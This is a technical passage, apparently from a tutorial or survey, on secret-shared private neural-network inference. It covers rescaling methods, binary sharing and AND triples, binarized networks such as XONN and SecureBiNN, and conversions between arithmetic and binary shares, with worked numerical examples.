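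The wrap count has to stay secret-shared. If a hospital holds the share 43 in a two-party sharing and learns that there was no wrap, it knows that the secret is at least 43. *FuseFSS* keeps its wrap bits shared for the same reason.

CrypTen's method still fails if x + r wraps, and *Curl* (Santos, Mouris and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the probabilistic methods with a remaining chance of error. Nillion (2024), the company where most of Curl's developers work, argues that these errors are too rare to notice in small models but add up in GPT-2. Nillion was promoting a competing framework, but the arithmetic above supports the point, since the expected number of failures is proportional to the number of rescalings.

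### Removing the gross failures

If the top bit of the secret x is 0, the parties can determine without a comparison whether the masked value wrapped. They open c = x + r, as in CrypTen, but also hold shares of r's top bit and of the rest of r after shifting. Because x's top bit is 0, the top bits of c and r differ exactly when adding the lower bits of x and r produces a carry.

With x = 54 and r = 100, c = x + r = 154. The top bit is 0 in r and 1 in c, so there was a carry. Without its top bit, c is 26. Dividing by 4 and rounding down gives 6 for c and 25 for r, and the carry of 128 becomes 32. The result is 6 − 25 + 32 = 13. In the real protocol, the parties know only c, while the 25 and r's top bit stay secret-shared.

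To handle negative numbers, the parties add 2^(ℓ−2) before rescaling and subtract 2^(ℓ−2−f) afterwards. This works for values below 2^(ℓ−2) in absolute value, so it uses one bit of the ring's range. The rounding is still probabilistic, but a wrap can no longer cause a large error. For three parties, Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues reduce online communication from ten ring elements and three rounds in an earlier protocol to two elements and one round, with three more elements in preprocessing.

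### Exact rescaling

An exact result needs two corrections to the locally divided shares:

⌊x/2^f⌋ = ⌊x₁/2^f⌋ + ⌊x₂/2^f⌋ + carry − wrap · 2^(ℓ−f).

The carry is 1 if the low f bits of the two shares add up to 2^f or more, and the wrap is 1 if the whole shares add up to 2^ℓ or more. The shares 43 and 11 give 10 + 2 + 1 = 13, because their low bits, 3 and 3, produce a carry and there is no wrap. The shares 143 and 167 produce both a carry and a wrap, so they give 35 + 41 + 1 − 64 = 13.

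Both corrections compare a number known to one party with a number known to the other, as in Yao's millionaires' problem. Rathee, Rathee and colleagues (2020) use these comparisons in *CRYPTFLOW2* to make private inference match an ordinary fixed-point program bit for bit. They object to approximate rescaling because its errors can accumulate until the output is arbitrarily far from the intended one.

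Their comparison of two 32-bit numbers takes 2,930 bits of communication and five rounds between two parties without a dealer, while garbled circuits take 16,384 bits and two rounds. Comparing once for each output of the ResNet-18 convolution takes about 73 megabytes. Between hospitals 20 milliseconds apart on a gigabit line, that adds roughly 0.7 seconds to this layer, while the local method adds none.

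The parties can also convert the whole value to binary shares, drop the low bits there, and convert back. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues timed all four approaches with three semi-honest parties on a network with a bandwidth of one gigabit per second and a delay of 2 milliseconds. The times are in seconds and include preprocessing.

| Rescaling method | ResNet-50, small images, 32-bit | Same, 64-bit | VGG-16, large images, 32-bit | Same, 64-bit |
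|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shifts of two addends | 5.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 19.3 |
| Probabilistic, with wrap correction | 5.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| Exact, with two corrections | 11.9 | 31.9 | 9.3 | 21.5 |
| Exact, through binary shares | 22.0 | 54.0 | 9.5 | 22.4 |

Exact rescaling more than doubles the time for ResNet-50, an image network with many layers. It matters much less for VGG-16, another image network, because max pooling takes up most of the time there.

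The parties can avoid some of this communication by rescaling after the ReLU instead of before it, since the ReLU already has to find the sign and the two steps can share much of the work. For VGG-16 with 32-bit shares and exact rescaling through binary shares, this cut total traffic from 1,305 to 1,039 megabytes. It also makes the local method less likely to fail, because the ReLU has turned every negative value into 0, and the local method practically never fails on 0.

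### The dispute over security

Cryptographers usually prove a protocol secure by comparing it with an ideal version in which a trusted party does the computation. The protocol is secure if a simulator, given only what a corrupt party would learn in the ideal version, can produce messages that are indistinguishable from the real ones, even when examined together with the outputs. For probabilistic rescaling, the natural trusted party uses fresh randomness to decide whether to round up.

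Li, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient 3PC for Binary Circuits with Application to Maliciously-Secure DNN Inference*, reported a "hidden security issue" in many probabilistic protocols: the random number that masks the secret also decides the rounding. For example, when x = 54, the result is always 13 if the protocol opens c = 154 and always 14 if it opens c = 153. The trusted party would instead round using a coin independent of c, so someone who knows that x is 54 and sees c = 154 with a result of 14 can tell that they are looking at the simulation.

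The extra information is small in this example. A party that learned the rounded result, 13, could conclude from the ideal version that x lies between 49 and 55. If it also knew c = 154, it could narrow the range to between 51 and 54. Such knowledge is of limited use because the parties evaluating a network open no rounded value before the final output, but a security proof still has to account for it.

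Some designers responded by switching to exact rescaling. Orca, a two-party system for GPUs, rounds with randomness that is separate from the mask. Santos and colleagues instead define a different trusted party for the ideal version of probabilistic rescaling, and prove that two widely used protocols match it, including the wrap-corrected kind described above. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues extend this approach to all the earlier schemes.

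This reply shows that the protocols meet another specification, which may be all that a neural network needs. It does not refute Li and colleagues, since the protocols still fail to match the trusted party with the independent coin. The proof is also in the stand-alone model, which covers protocols run one after another but not concurrently. Mohassel and Zhang framed their own proof in a stronger model that covers concurrent protocols. They considered the local method harmless because the parties exchange no messages, and nobody does see anything new during the step. The objection, however, concerns what the output reveals when combined with what a party already holds.

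Nillion switched from probabilistic rescaling to deterministic truncation in Wave, its successor to Curl, and lists the change among those that made Wave faster and more accurate (Nillion, 2025).

### Choosing ℓ and f

Probabilistic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, appears to do little harm to accuracy. Santos and colleagues cite 28 experiments by other researchers in which it was more accurate than rounding to the nearest integer 13 times, less accurate 13 times, and equally accurate twice. Gross failures and too few fractional bits do much more damage.

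More fractional bits make each number more precise but leave fewer bits for the integer part. The local method fails with probability exactly |x|/2^ℓ, which is v · 2^(2f−ℓ) for a layer output whose real value has magnitude v.

| Ring | f | Smallest step | Largest layer output before rescaling | Chance of local failure at size 1 | Expected failures in 200,704 outputs of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
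| 16 bits | 3 | 0.125 | 512 | 1 in 1,024 | 196 |
| 32 bits | 10 | 0.001 | 2,048 | 1 in 4,096 | 49 |
| 64 bits | 16 | 0.000015 | 2.1 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.00005 |
| 64 bits | 26 | 0.000000015 | 2,048 | 1 in 4,096 | 49 |

Piranha, a GPU system, recommended 26 fractional bits in a 64-bit ring with local rescaling. Bicoptor 2.0 found that Piranha's tests missed the rescaling failures because they did not draw random shares. It suggested 15 bits instead, in line with the 12 to 16 that most systems use.

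Too few fractional bits can also make training unstable. Mohassel and Zhang trained a linear model to tell handwritten zeros from other digits. With 13 fractional bits, the model behaved almost exactly as in ordinary training. With 6 bits, its accuracy fluctuated during training, and with 2 bits the fluctuations were larger.

Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues tested inference over many combinations of ring, fractional bits and rescaling method. A 16-bit ring was enough only for handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, VGG-16 matched its ordinary accuracy of over 80 percent in a 32-bit ring with 7 fractional bits under every method except those that used only local shifts, which needed 64 bits. VGG-16 has about 13.5 million convolution outputs, so with f = 7 in a 32-bit ring the formula predicts about 50 gross failures per image even if every output has size 1. The accuracy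 figures come from only 128 images, so a loss of about a percentage point could go undetected.

Local shifts are the fastest rescaling method at any given ring size, but VGG-16 needs 64-bit shares to use them safely and takes 19.3 seconds. Probabilistic rescaling with wrap correction takes 8.8 seconds because it needs only 32-bit shares. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues recommend starting with 32 bits and f = 10 for image networks, and consider 64 bits safer for larger models.

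A hospital can also lower the risk by training its classifier with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small and so shrinks the products. ResNet-50 trained this way on small images nearly reached its ordinary accuracy using local shifts, 32-bit shares and 6 fractional bits. Without weight decay, no number of fractional bits was enough in the 32-bit ring.

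## Binary sharing: XOR, AND and networks with one-bit weights

Under arithmetic sharing, the parties can't extract a number's sign or individual bits directly from their shares, because adding the shares produces carries. Under binary sharing, each party holds a share of every bit. The parties can compute any function of those bits with XOR, NOT and AND gates, and they need to exchange messages only for the AND gates. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson introduced this method in *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987).

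### The three gates

To XOR two secrets, each party XORs its own shares. With the earlier shares of 5 (201 and 204) and 7 (30 and 25), the parties get 201 XOR 30 = 215 and 204 XOR 25 = 213. These XOR to 2, which equals 5 XOR 7. For a NOT, only one party flips the bits of its share, since two flips would cancel.

For an AND, the parties can use the triples they use for products. *CryptPEFT* (2025), a paper on private inference with fine-tuned models, describes binary sharing as arithmetic sharing modulo 2. In that ring XOR is addition and AND is multiplication, so Beaver's method carries over with one-bit numbers. The parties hold shares of random bits a and b and of c = a AND b, which together make an AND triple. They open ε = x ⊕ a and δ = y ⊕ b, where ⊕ stands for XOR, and compute shares of

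z = c ⊕ εb ⊕ δa ⊕ εδ.

The table computes 5 AND 7 with one triple for each of the eight bit positions. As before, only the first party includes εδ.

| Quantity | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 00000101 | 11001001 | 11001100 |
| y = 7 | 00000111 | 00011110 | 00011001 |
| a | 10110010 | 01011100 | 11101110 |
| b | 01101011 | 11010001 | 10111010 |
| c = a AND b | 00100010 | 10010110 | 10110100 |
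| ε = x ⊕ a | 10110111 | 10010101 | 00100010 |
| δ = y ⊕ b | 01101100 | 11001111 | 10100011 |
| z = x AND y | 00000101 | 01101111 | 01101010 |

Each party sends two bits per AND, one for ε and one for δ, in a single round. The eight gates in the table therefore require 16 bits from each party. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had no triples and used oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver picks one of two messages without the sender learning which one.

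### Packing and depth

A processor works on 64 bits at a time, so a party can pack 64 shared bits into one machine word and evaluate 64 XOR gates with one instruction. Evaluating 64 AND gates takes about ten instructions and 128 bits of traffic per party, the same traffic as multiplying two shared 64-bit numbers. A program that stores each shared bit in its own 64-bit word uses 64 times the memory and, if it sends the words without packing them, 64 times the traffic.

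A 64-bit word can hold one whole number, which suits circuits that treat all bit positions alike, or the same bit of 64 different numbers, which suits circuits that treat positions differently. The second layout is called bit slicing. The parties can shift or reorder bits without communicating because this only rearranges the shares they already hold.

Packing reduces work but not the number of rounds. Only independent ANDs can share a round, so the number of rounds equals the circuit's depth, the largest number of ANDs on any path from input to output.

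To test whether a 64-bit secret is zero, the parties flip all its bits and AND the 64 results together, which takes 63 AND gates in any order. In a chain, each gate waits for the previous one, so the test takes 63 rounds, or 1.26 seconds between hospitals 20 milliseconds apart. Combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes 6 rounds, or 0.12 seconds.

Gates with three inputs reduce the depth further. *SecureBiNN* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a three-party system for image classification, uses them to AND three secret bits in one round. Each party opens three masked bits instead of two. The preprocessing material grows from three shared bits to seven, because the parties need the three masks, their three pairwise products and the product of all three. The third party prepares this material. It would have to send 14 bits per gate, but the parties generate most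 of the shares from common random seeds, so the third party sends only 4. With such gates the zero test takes 4 rounds.

### The sign of a sum

The most useful circuit for neural networks computes the top bit of the sum of two 64-bit numbers, p and q. When p and q are two parties' arithmetic shares of a secret, that bit is the secret's sign.

The top bit of the sum is p₆₃ ⊕ q₆₃ ⊕ c₆₃, where c₆₃ is the carry into the top position, so the parties need only that carry. A ripple-carry adder works it out from right to left, as in addition on paper. If pᵢ and qᵢ are equal, the carry out of position i equals pᵢ. If they differ, the carry coming in passes through. One formula covers both cases:

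cᵢ₊₁ = pᵢ ⊕ (pᵢ ⊕ qᵢ)(pᵢ ⊕ cᵢ).

Computing the carry at each position takes one AND, so carrying across the 63 positions below the top one takes 63 ANDs. Each AND waits for the previous carry, so the circuit also takes 63 rounds.

A prefix tree avoids the wait by describing blocks of positions before the incoming carry is known. A block generates a carry if one comes out of it whatever comes in, and it propagates if a carry comes out exactly when one goes in. For a single position, the generate bit is pᵢ AND qᵢ and the propagate bit is pᵢ ⊕ qᵢ. Two neighbouring blocks merge into one by the rules

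G = G_high ⊕ P_high · G_low and P = P_high · P_low.

The sums 201 + 60 and 201 + 50 from the first section, which stood for 5 and −5, show how this works.

| Position | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generates | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propagates | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

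Position 3 generates a carry and positions 4, 5 and 6 pass it on, so the carry into the top bit is 1. The sign bit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, which is correct for 5. With 50 (00110010) in place of 60, no position generates a carry and the sign bit is 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1, which is correct for −5.

For 64-bit numbers, the gate count is as follows.

1. The 63 generate bits take 63 ANDs in one round. The propagate bits are XORs.
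2. Merging 63 blocks into one takes 62 merges. If neighbours merge in pairs, six rounds are enough.
3. A merge takes two ANDs. The six merges that involve the lowest block take only one, because no carry enters at the bottom and its propagate bit is not needed.

The total is 63 + 2 · 62 − 6 = 181 ANDs in 7 rounds. With three-input gates, the parties can merge three blocks at a time and need 5 rounds.

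The tree uses almost three times as many gates as the ripple-carry adder, so which one is faster depends on the connection between the parties. The ResNet-18 convolution from the earlier sections has 200,704 outputs, and the parties can compute all their signs in parallel. The times below assume a one-gigabit-per-second connection and exclude local computation.

| Adder | ANDs per sign | Rounds | Traffic per party | Time at 20 ms delay | Time at 0.1 ms delay |
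|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 63 | 63 | 3.2 MB | 1.29 s | 0.03 s |
| Prefix tree | 181 | 7 | 9.1 MB | 0.21 s | 0.07 s |

Between hospitals the tree is six times faster. In one machine room it is more than twice as slow.

### The cost of a product

To multiply p by q in binary, the parties do long multiplication. Each bit qⱼ contributes a row, p AND qⱼ, shifted j places to the left. Bits beyond position 63 drop out of the ring, so the rows have 64, 63, and so on down to 1 bits, which takes 2,080 ANDs. Adding the rows takes one AND per carry, or 62 + 61 + … + 1 = 1,953 more. The total is 4,033 ANDs and 8,066 bits per party, compared with 128 bits per party for arithmetic sharing.

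The parties can save part of this traffic by masking and opening each bit of p and q only once, as they do for whole numbers with a matrix triple. The additions still need their 1,953 ANDs, so the traffic is still about 4,000 bits. Arithmetic sharing also needs only one round, compared with about 18 for a low-depth binary multiplier.

For the 1,000×1,000 layer, a million binary products take about a gigabyte per party, compared with 8 megabytes using an arithmetic matrix triple. The parties still have to add up the binary products.

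### Weights of plus and minus one

Multiplication takes more work when the factors have more bits. Binarized neural networks restrict the weights, and the activations passed between layers, to −1 and +1. Machine-learning researchers developed them to save memory and computation on small devices, and cryptographers later adopted them.

If 0 stands for −1 and 1 for +1, the product of two such values is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ. XNOR, the negation of XOR, gives exactly this. For two vectors of length n that agree in p positions, the dot product is p − (n − p), or

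dot product = 2 · popcount(XNOR) − n,

where popcount is the number of ones. Take 10110010 as the activations and 11100110 as the weights. The XNOR is 10101011, which has five ones, so the dot product is 2 · 5 − 8 = 2.

Under binary sharing, the parties can compute an XNOR without exchanging messages, even when the weights are secret. Each party XORs its own shares, and one party flips its result. All the multiplications in the layer therefore need no communication.

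Other operations also become simpler. A dot product of ±1 values is a whole number, so hidden layers need no rescaling and avoid the errors it causes. The activation function is the sign, and its one-bit output is the next layer's input. Batch normalization multiplies each output by a trained constant γ and adds another, β. It merges into the sign step because sign(γx + β) = sign(x + β/γ) for positive γ. Max pooling over bits is an OR, which the parties can build from NOT and AND. A 2×2 window takes three ANDs in two rounds, whereas *SecONNds* uses a chain of three ReLUs to pool a window of the same size over ordinary numbers.

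Unlike later layers, the first layer usually takes 8-bit inputs, because binarizing the scan would hurt accuracy more than binarizing the input to any other layer. With weights of ±1, the first layer adds or subtracts each pixel.

### Counting the ones

After the XNORs, the parties hold n shared bits and need to know how many are 1. Since the shares combine by XOR, adding them up locally would give only the parity of the count.

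The parties can count the ones by running adders on the shared bits. A full adder takes three bits and returns a sum bit and a carry bit, using one AND. Each adder reduces the number of bits by one, so a tree of them counts the ones among n bits with slightly fewer than n ANDs. For n = 1,023, this takes 1,013 ANDs and 9 rounds, with about 250 bytes of communication per party. The parties then compare the 10-bit count with a secret threshold, which takes a few dozen more gates.

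The other way, explained in the next section, is to convert each shared bit into an arithmetic share and add the shares locally. Ibarrondo, Chabanne and Önen (2021) do this in *Banners*, a three-party system. They point out that the conversion always takes two rounds, while the number of rounds for an adder tree grows with log₂ n. However, the conversion needs two ring multiplications for every bit counted.

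Both methods require communication for every weight each time the layer runs, which a matrix triple avoids. The comparison for a 1,000×1,000 layer is therefore closer than one would expect from the free XNORs. A sum of 1,000 values of ±1 lies between −1,000 and 1,000, so 11-bit arithmetic shares are enough.

| Method for a 1,000×1,000 layer of ±1 values | Traffic per party | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
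| 64-bit arithmetic sharing, separate triples | 16 MB | 1 |
| Binary sharing, XNOR and adder tree | 0.25 MB | about 10 |
| 11-bit arithmetic sharing, first input | 1.4 MB | 1 |
| 11-bit arithmetic sharing, weights already open under their mask | 0.0014 MB | 1 |

Finding the signs of the 1,000 sums in the 11-bit ring takes another 24 ANDs per sum, or 6 kilobytes in total. Binary sharing therefore sends much less data than ordinary multiplication. It also sends less than an 11-bit matrix triple until the sixth input, when the arithmetic version's total becomes lower. A hospital that tests its classifier on a thousand scans would be better off with the small ring, and system designers also moved toward small rings.

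### From XNOR gates back to arithmetic

The idea entered private inference with garbled circuits, which, as the first section explained, need few rounds but heavy traffic. In modern garbling, XOR and XNOR gates need no communication and each AND gate needs 256 bits. *XONN* (Riazi, Samragh and colleagues, 2019) lets two parties evaluate a whole binarized network this way, with an adder tree for the counting. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of layers. The first layer uses oblivious transfer. The data owner masks each pixel and its negative with the same random number, and the model owner's weight bit selects which of the two the model owner receives.

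Riazi and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their version of Fitnet, a network with nine convolutions, reached 81.85 percent accuracy after they tripled its width and removed the least useful channels. Classifying each image took 5.79 seconds and required sending 2.6 gigabytes of data. Gazelle, an earlier system that combines homomorphic encryption with garbled circuits, took 15.48 seconds at comparable accuracy but sent less than half as much data. Riazi and colleagues estimated Gazelle's time by raising the measured 12.9 seconds to account for a protection that its implementation left out.

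The untrimmed network performs 105 million multiplications, each using one AND gate. At 256 bits per AND, the traffic should be 3.36 gigabytes, close to the 3.40 that Riazi and colleagues report. Their table labels such figures as megabytes, which Ibarrondo and colleagues took for a misprint, and the calculation confirms that they were right. With AND triples, the same gates would take about 26 megabytes per party online, plus the triples.

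*Banners*, by Ibarrondo and colleagues, computes the XNORs on XOR shares instead of in a garbled circuit. Its traffic is still almost the same as XONN's, 3.18 gigabytes for the triple-width Fitnet, because it converts every bit. The system detects one cheating party out of three and stops, whereas XONN as tested assumes semi-honest parties. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it was 27 percent slower than XONN on average.

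*SecureBiNN*, by Zhu and colleagues, replaces XNOR with ordinary arithmetic. It stores each weight as +1 or −1 in the smallest ring that can hold the layer's sums, with two spare bits for safety. Most weights in the triple-width Fitnet are in 17-bit rings. Three parties each hold two of three arithmetic shares, so they can compute the linear layers without exchanging messages. They then find the signs with a prefix tree of two-input and three-input ANDs, which is small because the numbers are short. By the count above, a 17-bit sign takes 42 two-input ANDs, against 181 for 64 bits. For max pooling, the parties encode the activations as 0 and 1, add up the window, subtract 1 and take the sign, so one comparison is enough for a window of any size.

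| System, on a binarized Fitnet for CIFAR-10 | Computing parties | Width | Accuracy | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riazi and colleagues | 2 | 1× | 67% | 390 MB | 1.4 s |
| Riazi and colleagues | 2 | 3×, trimmed | 81.85% | 2,599 MB | 5.8 s |
| Ibarrondo and colleagues | 3 | 3× | 82% | 3,180 MB | 13.3 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 1× | 68.8% | 3.1 MB | 0.11 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 3× | 81.5% | 16.6 MB | 0.53 s |

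The times come from fast local networks, except that Ibarrondo and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay to each link. Part of the drop from gigabytes to 16.6 megabytes comes from using a third party, which must not collude with either of the others. Zhu and colleagues also ran their servers in three Chinese cities, 36 milliseconds apart with a bandwidth of 5 megabytes per second. There the single-width network took 2.8 seconds and the triple-width one 3.4 seconds, although the second sent more than five times as much data. At such distances, most of the time goes to waiting for communication rounds.

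Two-party systems made the same change. *On the Application of Binary Neural Networks in Oblivious Inference* (Samragh, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) kept garbled circuits for the sign functions and moved the linear layers to arithmetic shares with oblivious transfer. For a Fitnet at 2.5 times the normal width, this cut the linear layers' traffic from 2.16 to 0.15 gigabytes. Traffic for the other layers rose from 0.09 to 0.25 gigabytes because the parties had to convert between arithmetic shares and garbled circuits.

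### The 2024 systems

*FSSiBNN* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where the model owner is one of the two computing parties and knows the weights. The data owner masks its input, and the two parties prepare the product of the weights and the mask in advance. They compute the signs with function secret sharing, which takes one round of communication once each party holds its key. Each layer can use a ring of a different size, and the sign step moves the values from one ring to the next with no extra overhead. The largest network tested, VGG16 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of downsized photographs, took 8.8 seconds and 25 megabytes of communication. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, FSSiBNN used less communication than FLEXBNN, a three-party system from 2023 (6.0 against 7.9 megabytes), but took longer (2.2 against 1.5 seconds).

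Yang and colleagues report that their traffic is about 1/577 of XONN's. That comparison appears to leave out their keys, while XONN's figure includes its garbled circuits, which are the counterpart of those keys. By Yang and colleagues' formula, the key for computing the sign of an 8-bit number has 1,094 bits. They count 12,900 sign computations for a small digit classifier, so each party needs at least 1.8 megabytes of keys, compared with 0.133 megabytes of reported traffic.

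If a dealer makes the keys, the only burden is storage. If the two parties make them without a dealer, the data and time required are prohibitive, based on figures Yang and colleagues cite. A key for 8-bit numbers takes 18 joint evaluations of AES, a standard cipher, at about 200 kilobytes each. The 12,900 keys for one image therefore take about 46 gigabytes and, at 100 to 1,000 evaluations per second, between 4 and 39 minutes.

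*CBNN* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a three-party system, departs furthest from the original idea by binarizing only the activations and keeping 32-bit weights. This fits arithmetic sharing, where a share of +1 is as long as a share of any other number in the ring. To reduce traffic, it replaces ordinary convolutions with separable ones, which filter each channel alone and then mix the channels. To recover accuracy, it trains the network to imitate a larger, full-precision one (knowledge distillation).

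Their modified Fitnet reached 81.53 percent on CIFAR-10 with 8.3 megabytes and 0.31 seconds on a local network. Without the separable convolutions it reached 83.52 percent with 12.6 megabytes and 0.53 seconds. Over a long-distance network, Dong and colleagues report 0.87 seconds against 3.45 for *SecureBiNN*. Zhu and colleagues measured the 3.45 seconds on a line with an eighth of the bandwidth and less than half the delay, so the ratio is of little use for comparing the protocols.

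Their sign protocol can leak information about the secret, so it needs a closer look before a hospital relies on it. The parties multiply the secret by a random number, possibly flip the sign, and open the product. An additive mask would hide the secret completely, but this product is 0 whenever the secret is 0, and it is odd only if the secret is odd.

### What binarization costs in accuracy

The fairest test of binarization compares the same network with and without it. Riazi and colleagues binarized a seven-convolution network from MiniONN, an earlier two-party system. The full-precision version reaches 81.61 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

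| Version of the MiniONN network | Accuracy | Traffic in XONN | Time in XONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 81.61% | – | – |
| Binarized, same width | 72% | 1.26 GB | 4.0 s |
| Binarized, 2× width | 80% | 4.98 GB | 15.1 s |
| Binarized, 3× width | 83% | 11.15 GB | 33.5 s |

Binarization lowers accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Widening the network can recover the loss but takes about nine times the traffic, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the width. The baseline is also modest, since ordinary networks exceed 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best binarized result in *XONN* is 88 percent, from larger networks that need at least two minutes and over 40 gigabytes per image. Samragh and colleagues still list low accuracy as an open problem.

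The loss is smaller on easy tasks. Three of the groups classified photographs of blood cells as infected with malaria or not, each using its own network and data split.

| Malaria cell images | Accuracy | Traffic | Time, local network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riazi and colleagues | 95.0% | 121 MB | 0.48 s |
| Samragh and colleagues | 94.7% | 81 MB | 0.7 s |
| Zhu and colleagues | 93.0% | 1.9 MB | 0.07 s |

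None of the three gives results for a full-precision network on the same images, so the table does not show how much binarization reduced accuracy. On MNIST digits, where almost any network does well, the binarized networks reach 97 to 99 percent.

Encryption barely reduces accuracy. The parties in *Banners* perform exactly the same operations as the unprotected network, and Yang and colleagues measured a loss of at most 0.07 percentage points on MNIST. The larger loss comes from training with one-bit values, which a hospital has to do itself because it cannot just round the weights of a finished classifier. Samragh and colleagues report that binarized networks train slowly and converge poorly. To help with this, they train one network that can run at several widths, so the owner can choose between accuracy and speed afterwards.

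### Larger models

Yang and colleagues give no accuracy for VGG16, the largest network in these tests. They write that transformers would need further work, mainly because the data owner's device has to help make the preprocessing material and store it.

The closest attempt on secret shares is *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025), which runs BERT, Google's 2018 text model. The weights have one bit but the activations have four, so the parties cannot multiply with XNOR gates. Instead, three semi-honest parties combine multiplication on shares with lookup tables. The model owner publishes the embedding table.

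Work on current language models with very low-precision weights has so far relied on homomorphic encryption. *ENSI* (2025) targets BitNet, a variant of the LLaMA architecture whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, and *Fiona* (2026) uses weights with the same three values to speed up inference on encrypted data. Both keep the activations at higher precision, so neither uses a binarized network in the sense of *XONN*.

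## Converting between the two: a ReLU step by step

Most hospitals will want to use the classifiers they already have, which use ordinary weights and activations instead of one-bit ones. The parties then need arithmetic sharing for the weighted sums and binary sharing for the signs. In every layer they must convert shares from one form to the other and back without revealing the values.

Earlier researchers had also combined techniques, mostly homomorphic encryption for sums and garbled circuits for comparisons, but their conversions were so slow that they gained little. *ABY* (Demmler, Schneider and Zohner, 2015) joined arithmetic sharing, binary sharing and garbled circuits in one two-party system with fast conversions between them. The name stands for arithmetic, Boolean and Yao, after Andrew Yao, who invented garbled circuits. On a local network, converting two numbers from garbled to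 arithmetic form, multiplying them and converting the product back took 183 microseconds in the online phase, compared with 970 for multiplying them inside a garbled circuit.

CrypTen, the framework of Knott and colleagues, took over the arithmetic and binary parts and extended them to any number of parties.

### From arithmetic to binary (A2B)

Each party knows every bit of its own arithmetic share, so the parties can use their shares as secret inputs to a binary adder. Because the shares sum to the secret, the adder outputs a binary sharing of the secret.

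1. Each party splits the bits of its own arithmetic share into XOR shares and gives one to every party.
2. The parties add the shared numbers with a binary adder, ignoring any carry out of the top bit.

With two parties, step 1 needs no messages. In *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis*, De Cock, Dowsley and colleagues (2020) have each party use the bits of its arithmetic share as its XOR share of that number, while the other party uses zeros. If the arithmetic shares are 35 and 234, the XOR shares of 35 are 35 and 0, and those of 234 are 0 and 234. These shares don't look random, but each party holds only what it already knew, and the AND gates mask every bit before opening it.

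Demmler and colleagues run the adder as a garbled circuit and get the binary shares from it with no further communication. In a garbled circuit, one party holds two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The other party holds the key that matches the bit's actual value but can't tell which one it is. The keys are random except that the lowest bits of a pair always differ. The lowest bits of the 0-key and the other party's key therefore XOR to the secret bit, so the parties already have a binary sharing. Converting a 64-bit number this way takes two messages and about 6 kilobytes of communication, including the setup.

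Once the parties have the bits, they can run several tests on them. De Cock and colleagues use this to compute an activation function that returns 0 for inputs below −1/2, 1 for inputs above 1/2, and z + 1/2 in between. The parties convert z + 1/2 once instead of making the usual two comparisons. Its sign bit shows whether the result is 0. If the number is not negative, any 1 among its whole-number bits means the result is 1. The parties skip the highest bits, because in numbers of limited size these only repeat the sign.

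### From binary to arithmetic (B2A)

XOR shares of a bit don't work as arithmetic shares. The shares 1 and 1 stand for 0 under XOR but add up to 2. For two bits b₁ and b₂, the correct relation is

b₁ ⊕ b₂ = b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂.

De Cock and colleagues evaluate the right-hand side directly, which takes one multiplication of secrets, or 128 bits per party in a 64-bit ring.

Knott and colleagues reduce this to one bit per party by preparing a random bit r in advance. The parties hold r in both forms, as XOR shares and as arithmetic shares. To convert a bit b, they open m = b ⊕ r and compute

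[b] = [r] + m − 2m[r],

where the square brackets stand for arithmetic shares. This is the same relation with m and r as the two bits, since b = m ⊕ r. Because m is public, every party can compute its share locally, with one of them adding m. If m is 0, the shares of b are simply those of r. If m is 1, they are the shares of 1 − r. As with any other mask, the parties can use each r only once.

To convert a whole 64-bit number, the parties convert all its bits at the same time and add them up with their place values:

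[x] = 2^0[b₀] + 2^1[b₁] + … + 2^63[b₆₃].

This takes 64 random bits but still only one round, and each party sends 64 bits. Demmler and colleagues avoid the random bits by using an oblivious transfer for each position i. The sender holds b₁ and offers two messages, b₁ · 2^i − ρ and (1 − b₁) · 2^i − ρ, where ρ is a random number that becomes its arithmetic share. The receiver's bit b₂ selects the first message if it is 0 and the second if it is 1. The receiver therefore gets (b₁ ⊕ b₂) · 2^i − ρ, which is its share.

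A ReLU needs only one bit converted back, because the parties still have their arithmetic shares of the number itself.

### The ReLU of 13 and of −3

Rescaling the product in the earlier example gave 13, which represents 3.25 with two fractional bits. The parties hold it as the shares 35 and 234 modulo 256. To compute its ReLU, they find its sign, convert the sign into arithmetic shares of 0 or 1, and multiply the shared value by that bit.

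The parties start with the low seven bits of their shares, which are 35 for the share 35 and 234 − 128 = 106 for the share 234. These add up to 141, which is at least 128, so a 1 carries into the top bit. The top bits of the shares are 0 and 1, so the sign bit is 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and the number is not negative. Neither party sees the sum or the carry, because the adder works on shared bits throughout.

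One party flips its share of the sign, so the two parties now hold shares of b, the "not negative" bit, which is 1 here. The prepared random bit is r = 0, with arithmetic shares 200 and 56. The parties open m = b ⊕ r = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The first party computes 200 + 1 − 2 · 200 = −199, which wraps to 57. The second computes 56 − 2 · 56 = −56, which wraps to 200. These arithmetic shares of b add up to 257, which is 1 modulo 256.

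Finally, the parties multiply x by b using a multiplication triple with u = 90, v = 17 and w = uv, which wraps to 250.

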